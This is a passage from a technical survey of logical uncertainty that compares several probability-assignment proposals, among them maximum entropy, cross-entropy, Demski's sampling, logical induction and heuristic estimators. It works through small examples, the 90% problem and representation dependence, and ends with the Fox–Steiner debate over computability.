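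These are the programme's clearest successes, but they concern random objects, where the presumption of independence has the best chance of being right. ARC's concern is trained networks, because sampling can miss their rare failures. Training also gives these networks structure that random ones lack. The 2026 paper extends the conjecture to trained networks only if the algorithm also receives information about how training produced the weights.

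### Cherry-picked arguments

A heuristic estimator, like Demski's Bayesian reasoners, can be trolled by whoever chooses the arguments it is given. For example, the estimate for a sum of 1,000 terms, each +1 or −1 with no visible pattern, starts at 0, and the true total is probably within about 60 of that. An adversary who presents the values of only the positive terms can push the estimate to around 500.

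For some infinite sums, an adversary can keep misleading the estimator no matter how many terms it has already seen. Suppose the term for x is +1 or −1 divided by x^(2/3), with random signs. The whole sum almost surely converges, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative ones to minus infinity, so the adversary always has enough terms left to drive the estimate as far as it likes in either direction. Christiano, Neyman and Xu show that a debate between two sides doesn't solve this. If a third of the numerators are +2 and the rest −1, and the sides take turns presenting one term each, the side arguing for a high total gains more per turn, and the estimate goes to infinity even though the true sum is finite.

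Their first reply is that an estimate is a reasonable belief only if nobody selected the arguments to mislead. Allowing for selection requires beliefs about where the arguments came from, which an estimator lacks. This seems right, but it omits something a reasoner dealing with strangers would need.

They also suspect that only badly behaved quantities cause serious problems. With a good estimator, once a strong argument has set the estimate, further arguments should not move it much, even if they are misleading. This can work for twin primes when the range is large enough. Below one million, an adversary could push the estimated number of pairs from about 8,250 to about 12,000 by presenting 4,000 verified pairs and no failures. Below 2^256 there should be about 5 × 10^72 pairs, so even a billion hand-picked ones would not visibly change the estimate, and only a real discovery about primes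 would move it.

Hilton has proposed a partial remedy called *surprise accounting*, which counts every computation in an argument against it. The list of 4,000 pairs would receive a far larger penalty than the short argument about division by small primes. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues concede that an estimator given the list would still produce a misleading estimate. The penalty helps people searching for good arguments to prefer short explanations over long lists of selected facts.

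## What the proposals share and where they differ

In 2014 Steiner noticed that several of these proposals look alike when their resources are limited. *Top down and bottom up logical probabilities* compares Christiano's optimisation, which Steiner counts as top-down, with Steiner's own maximum-entropy proposal, and adds a version of Demski's sampling with a finite pool and a time limit. All three start with some weights, check some of the sentences in a pool for contradictions, and adjust the weights accordingly. Christiano's method does this by solving one optimisation problem, and Demski's by discarding any sentence that fails a short check. Maximum entropy fits this description if we count equal weights on all the cells as its starting point.

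A reader summed up the proposals' common approach as a starting distribution modified by repeated consistency checks. Steiner thought this summary was partly misleading, because a method could also produce all its probabilities at once or by random sampling. The methods have similar components, especially the kinds of relations that each one proves.

Steiner had noticed the similarity between the first two proposals about a week earlier, and chose Christiano's report as the top-down example because of it. Steiner discloses this as a "minor confession", admits that the selection bias makes it hard to draw general conclusions, and adds Demski's proposal as one more case. This helps only a little, since Steiner had to modify Demski's proposal before comparing it.

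Garrabrant's *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* groups approaches by where they assume logical omniscience, and this grouping suggests why these three match. Some approaches assume it everywhere and assign probabilities only to sentences that the axioms leave open. Others assume it only for a finite set of sentences or deductive rules. A third group studies what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Demski's exact prior belongs to the first group, but Steiner's pool and time limit move it to the second, where the other two already were. Some of the convergence therefore comes from imposing these limits.

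### One problem under several methods

A small example shows how similar the proposals are. The reasoner knows from the start that exactly one of the sentences A, B and C is true. A is one symbol shorter than the other two, so its length weight is twice as large as each of theirs. Each negation has the same weight as the sentence it negates.

*Maximum entropy* ignores the lengths. Three of the eight cells survive, with equal probability, so A gets 1/3.

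*Weighted entropy*, the simpler formula in Hahn's workshop note, adds up −μ(φ)P(φ) log P(φ) over all six sentences. Write a for P(A), and b for P(B) and P(C), which are equal by symmetry, so b = (1 − a)/2. The sum is greatest when moving a little probability from B and C to A no longer changes it:

1. This happens when 2 log((1 − a)/a) = log((1 − b)/b). The 2 is A's extra weight.
2. Substituting for b gives ((1 − a)/a)² = (1 + a)/(1 − a).
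3. Multiplying out gives 2a³ − 2a² + 3a − 1 = 0, whose only real solution is a ≈ 0.397.

Christiano's report uses *cross-entropy*, which leads in the same way to 4a² + a − 1 = 0, so a = (√17 − 1)/8, or about 0.390.

*Demski's sampling* draws from the six sentences, whose weights add up to 8:

1. It draws A first with probability 2/8, which makes A true.
2. It draws "not A", B or C first with probability 4/8, which makes A false.
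3. It draws "not B" or "not C" first with probability 2/8. Two candidates are then left, A and one other. Asserting A is as likely as denying it, and the same holds for the other candidate, so A wins half the time.

The total is 2/8 + 1/8 = 3/8. If the pool contains only A, B and C, the first sentence drawn is the true one, and A gets 2/4 = 1/2.

| Method | P(A) | P(B) and P(C) | P(not A) |
|---|---|---|---|
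| Maximum entropy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Weighted entropy | 0.397 | 0.302 | 0.603 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.390 | 0.305 | 0.610 |
| Demski's sampling, with negations | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.625 |
| Demski's sampling, without negations | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

Steiner used a case like the last row to argue that Demski's method amounts to applying length weights. With three exclusive and exhaustive sentences, the one picked first wins, so each sentence's chance of being picked first acts as its starting weight. This holds for a pool without negations. In Steiner's outline of Christiano's method, however, the pool includes the negation of every sentence, and when Demski's pool includes them too, the first draw determines which sentence wins only three quarters of the time.

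The three weighted methods with negations still give similar values here, between 0.375 and 0.397. Their results diverge when the lengths differ more. In the earlier example, where exactly one of four sentences is true and the fourth is ten symbols longer than the others, cross-entropy gave the fourth a probability of about 1 in 1,540 and weighted entropy gave it almost zero. Demski's sampling gives it about 1/8, because the process often rules out the three short sentences and leaves the long one as the last candidate.

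The methods can disagree even when the starting weights are equal. With equal weights, they all give A, B and C 1/3 each, as any method that treats the three sentences alike must. They differ on the earlier example of a general statement U and its instance Q(0), with equal weights for both and for their negations. Maximum entropy gave U a probability of 1/3 and Demski's sampling gave it 3/8. Both weighted formulas give U and Q(0) 1/2 each, because those values satisfy the implication and nothing in the formulas rewards moving away from 1/2. The starting weights and the proved relation are the same in every case, so the differences come from how each method chooses among the probabilities that the relation allows.

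Some methods fall between Steiner's proofs about any combination of sentences and Christiano's checks on pairs. One is to use the maximum-entropy distribution that fits given probabilities for pairs, but this is hard to calculate with. János Kramár, who wrote about updating Christiano's probabilities, mentions *sum-product networks* as a possible way around this difficulty. These represent the probability of each complete combination of truth values as a polynomial, and allow only polynomials that simplify to a manageable number of additions and multiplications. Updating is then easy, though the reasoner would probably have to replace the polynomial with a simpler approximation from time to time to stop it growing.

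### Which way the length weight pushes

The weight in weighted entropy moves the probabilities of both A and "not A" towards 1/2. A's probability rises only because it started below 1/2, and the probability of "not A" falls from 0.667 to 0.603. Since the two sentences are equally short, the table does not show that shorter sentences are more likely to be true.

Making A shorter still confirms this. If A's weight is w times that of B, Demski's sampling with negations gives

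P(A) = (w + 1)/(2w + 4)

This is 1/3 for w = 1 and 3/8 for w = 2, and it approaches 1/2 from below as w grows. Without the negations, the formula is w/(w + 2), which approaches 1.

The result therefore depends heavily on whether the pool includes negations. Suppose exactly two of A, B and C are true, so that equal treatment gives each 2/3. With negations in the pool, Demski's sampling lowers A to 5/8, closer to 1/2. Without them it raises A to 5/6, since A fails only if the process draws both B and C before it. A pool without negations does favour short sentences, but it is useless for most purposes because the process eventually accepts any sentence that nothing contradicts, giving it probability 1.

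In the discussion of the thought experiments that Steiner published under the name Manfred, Garrabrant interpreted the weight differently for each proposal. In Christiano's, it means the reasoner should try harder to stay neutral about simple sentences. In Demski's, with a sentence and its negation equally likely to be drawn, it makes the truth values of simple sentences more likely to affect complicated ones than the other way round. In Garrabrant's own proposal, it represents how much one cares about being right about simple sentences.

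Steiner accepted that Demski's scheme pushes simple sentences towards 1/2 but was less sure that Christiano's does, since cross-entropy "tries to make the probability proportional to the pre-prior". Either description can be right, depending on whether the pool includes negations. If it contains only A, B and C, minimising cross-entropy gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, in proportion to their weights. Adding their negations lowers A's probability to 0.390 and restores the pull towards 1/2.

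Steiner defended the focus on exclusive and exhaustive lists by pointing out that any knowledge can be put in that form. For example, if exactly five of seven sentences are true, there are 21 ways to choose the five, and exactly one is correct. But the sentences stating these 21 possibilities are longer than the original seven, so a method that weights sentences by length may give a different answer after the translation.

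The size of the push also depends on how fast the weights shrink. One reader argued that the weights have to shrink at least exponentially on average, because the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length. Steiner replied that this doesn't apply when there are only three options, where a power law would do no harm. If A has 100 symbols and the others 101, and the weight is 1 divided by the square of the length, A's weight is only about 2% larger. Demski's sampling with negations would then give A a probability of 0.334 instead of 0.375.

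### Does this explain the 90% problem?

In the 90% problem, a reasoner who knows that 90% of a long list of claims are true still gives the short claims a probability of about 1/2. A small version has ten claims, exactly nine of which are true, and the reasoner accepts this total before settling anything else. One claim is shorter than the other nine, which are all the same length.

| Method | Short claim, one symbol shorter | Short claim, ten symbols shorter |
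|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Demski's sampling | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Weighted entropy | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Having exactly one false claim out of ten produces the same effect as the problem with A, B and C, except that there are ten candidates and we are asking about their negations. The pull towards 1/2 raises the probability of A above 1/3 and lowers that of the short claim below 0.9. If exactly five of the ten claims were true, there would be no pull, since every claim would get 1/2 whatever its length. In the discussion of *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, Steiner noticed something similar about a different kind of prior, one that favours simple patterns of true and false claims. Under that prior, if half the claims are true, the complexity of a number has essentially no effect on the probability of the claim about it.

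In Demski's sampling, the effect appears only when the process settles the total before most of the claims, as in the dispute over Hahn's note. The miniature is set up to follow that order. It also contains no rules, so we can't use it to answer Demski's question of whether simple rules outweigh the coin flips.

### How the list of sentences changes the answer

Maximum entropy avoids the 90% problem, but the probabilities it assigns depend on how the reasoner divides up the possibilities. For example, if the alternatives for the last digit of the trillionth prime are "1", "3" and "7 or 9", then "1" gets probability 1/3. If the reasoner splits "7 or 9" into "7" and "9", then "1" gets 1/4, although the reasoner has learned nothing about whether the digit is 1.

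Splitting C also changes A's probability under the other methods. Suppose, as before, that A has twice the weight of B, and that each half of C is as long as B. The split then lowers A's probability from 0.397 to 0.346 under weighted entropy, from 0.390 to 0.326 under cross-entropy, and from 0.375 to 0.313 under Demski's sampling with negations.

Length weights can reduce this effect. If each half of C is one symbol longer than C, the two halves together weigh as much as C did. Sampling without negations then leaves A at exactly 1/2, and sampling with negations lowers it only to 0.351. This advantage over equal weights depends on how long the halves are. In the prime example, "it is 7" is shorter than "it is 7 or 9", so the halves would weigh more than the whole.

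Adding an unrelated sentence doesn't change the probabilities that maximum entropy assigns to the others, as we saw with Steiner's robot. *Measure Selection* (2013) calls this property *language independence* and distinguishes it from *representation independence*, which maximum entropy lacks. A representation-independent method would give the same answer when someone describes the same situation in a richer vocabulary.

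Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, give two examples in which a probability depends on the choice of basic terms. In the first, someone who knows nothing about an object gives "it is colourful" a probability of 1/2. If "colourful" instead means "red, blue or green", and each colour is a separate sentence, the probability is 7/8, because seven of the eight combinations of true and false make the object colourful. In the second, half of all birds fly. Maximum entropy gives "it is a bird" a probability of 1/2 if the basic terms are "bird" and "flies", but 2/3 if they are "bird" and "flying bird", because being a bird then covers two of the three possible cases.

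They then prove that this fault isn't specific to maximum entropy. Any method of inference that is representation-independent and ignores irrelevant information is essentially *entailment*, which draws only the conclusions that hold for every probability assignment compatible with the premises. For A, B and C, entailment allows only the conclusion that A's probability is between 0 and 1.

Hacking and Gaifman allow any probabilities that respect the relations a reasoner has recognised. This is close to entailment, so their proposals don't favour one way of dividing up the alternatives and can't explain why an unknown digit of π should get probability 1/10. A method that does derive such numbers from bare facts has to depend partly on the language used to state them. Halpern and Koller also prove that a representation-independent method can't make even the simplest default assumption of independence,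 that two sentences are independent when nothing is known about them. Heuristic estimators rely on a default of this kind, the presumption of independence.

Halpern and Koller's theorem concerns inference from a set of premises. A Bayesian who starts with a fixed prior can translate it into a new vocabulary along with everything else, but still has to choose the prior in some language. As a compromise, Halpern and Koller require the same answer only under suitable changes of vocabulary. Replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green" might count as suitable, but replacing "red" with "sparrow" would not. They use relative entropy to build methods that meet this weaker requirement, and one of these methods keeps a default assumption of independence. For arithmetic, someone would still have to say which changes of vocabulary are suitable.

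### The eight proposals side by side

The three-sentence problem leaves out the proposals whose main claims concern infinitely many sentences or the long run. The table covers all eight.

| Proposal | What it fixes first | What a computer can do | What it guarantees at a finite time | How it learns general statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther | Coherence, and the Gaifman and Cournot conditions | It can't calculate or even approximate the prior | Nothing, since no algorithm produces it | Instances push the probability towards 1, but true statements of arithmetic have probability 1 from the start |
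| Hacking and Gaifman | The logical relations the reasoner has recognised | It can check a small pool, but the rules don't select the numbers | No sure loss to someone who knows no more logic | Left open |
| Steiner's maximum entropy | The theorems proved so far | It can count cells, in time that grows exponentially with the pool | One answer that respects every theorem proved so far | Proving every derived instance only brings the probability back to 1/2 |
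| Demski's prior | A random way of drawing sentences | It can approximate the prior | No known distance from the limit | Instances raise the probability, though not always to 1 |
| Christiano's optimisation | Cheap checks and length weights | It can find the starting assignment efficiently, but not update it both quickly and accurately | Local coherence, and a minimum probability where the constraints allow it | By conditioning on instances it was unsure of |
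| Eisenstat's prior | A way of drawing sentences, and a description of what a new theorem tells the reasoner | It can calculate the prior to any accuracy, slowly | Limits on how far theorems can move an open sentence | Proved instances only bring the probability back to 1/2 |
| Logical induction | A ban on exploitation by efficient traders | It can calculate the prices, far too slowly to use | Nothing about any particular day | The price of ever larger blocks of instances tends to 1 |
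| Heuristic estimators | A presumption of independence, and rules for revising it | It can run several partial methods | Exact answers for some circuits, but no known estimator with all the desired properties | From arguments about structure, with no learning from instances |

Heuristic estimators give exact answers for some circuits, but most other guarantees that hold at a finite time concern relations between probabilities or bounds on them. Christiano's reasoner guarantees that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and Eisenstat's guarantees that the probability of an open sentence won't fall below its length weight. Neither guarantee makes a particular probability accurate. Demski's prior and logical induction have stronger guarantees about the limits of the probabilities, but these don't cover the probabilities a user gets by stopping the program at a given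 time.

The strongest results about general statements come from priors that handle such statements before their instances, as Demski's sampling does whenever it draws U first. Eisenstat told a reading group in 2015 that some close relatives of Fallenstein's version of the maximum-entropy proposal are *dogmatic*, meaning that they rule out something that could be true, and conjectured that the original is too.

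Demski's original prior has a related weakness, not shown in the table, which is that it doesn't give positive probability to all of PA's axioms together. PA has infinitely many axioms, because induction is a separate axiom for each property that its language can express, and the prior draws sentences one at a time. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes overcoming this as the key advance of the modified prior, which draws programs instead.

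### Fox and Steiner on where to start

Benjamin Fox, a LessWrong contributor, disagreed with Steiner about whether a theory of logical uncertainty should be computable from the start. Fox had tried bottom-up approaches many times without success and had seen others fail. He argued that a top-down theory would at least be a starting point, even if nobody could carry it out, and gave Solomonoff induction as an example of a completely top-down theory that is still "a very powerful theoretical tool". Steiner would not accept any method that takes "longer than just brute-forcing the right answer", and recommended a bottom-up approach for Fox's problem.

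Fox regarded statements that have a proof nobody has found yet as the important part of logical uncertainty. Steiner's test suits these statements well, because a search through all possible proofs will eventually settle each one. A reasoner that could find the last digit of a prime in an hour gains nothing from a method that takes two hours to produce a probability for it. The test is much less informative about Goldbach's conjecture, because no finite calculation is known to settle it.

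Among the methods run on A, B and C, Demski's sampling shows what passing the test might involve. Estimating A's probability of 3/8 to within about 0.01 takes roughly 2,300 runs, which is little computation if each consistency check is short. If the checks run long enough to find *every* contradiction, the advantage disappears, because the same search would often have settled the question. Logical induction fails the test badly for any sentence that an ordinary program can decide.

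The comparison with Solomonoff induction helps Fox less than it seems to. Solomonoff's ideal predictor is uncertain about the next digit of a sequence until it sees it, so its probabilities are a sensible model for a weaker predictor. A coherent ideal reasoner about arithmetic is not uncertain about the statements Fox cared about, because it gives every provable one a probability of 1. An uncomputable theory could help with those statements only if it described a reasoner that was still uncertain about them.

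Fox's own draft had a version of the three-sentence problem. It assigned probability 1/2 to every sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. A reader pointed out that if three such sentences are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add up to 3/2, but the probability that one of them is true cannot exceed 1. Fox conceded that the draft assigned a number to each sentence but did not yet define a probability measure.

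Steiner's rule is sensible for choosing a method to run, but it would have been a poor guide to research, because the Sawin–Demski theorem and the construction of a prior that resists trolling both came from work on probability assignments that are too slow to use or impossible to compute.
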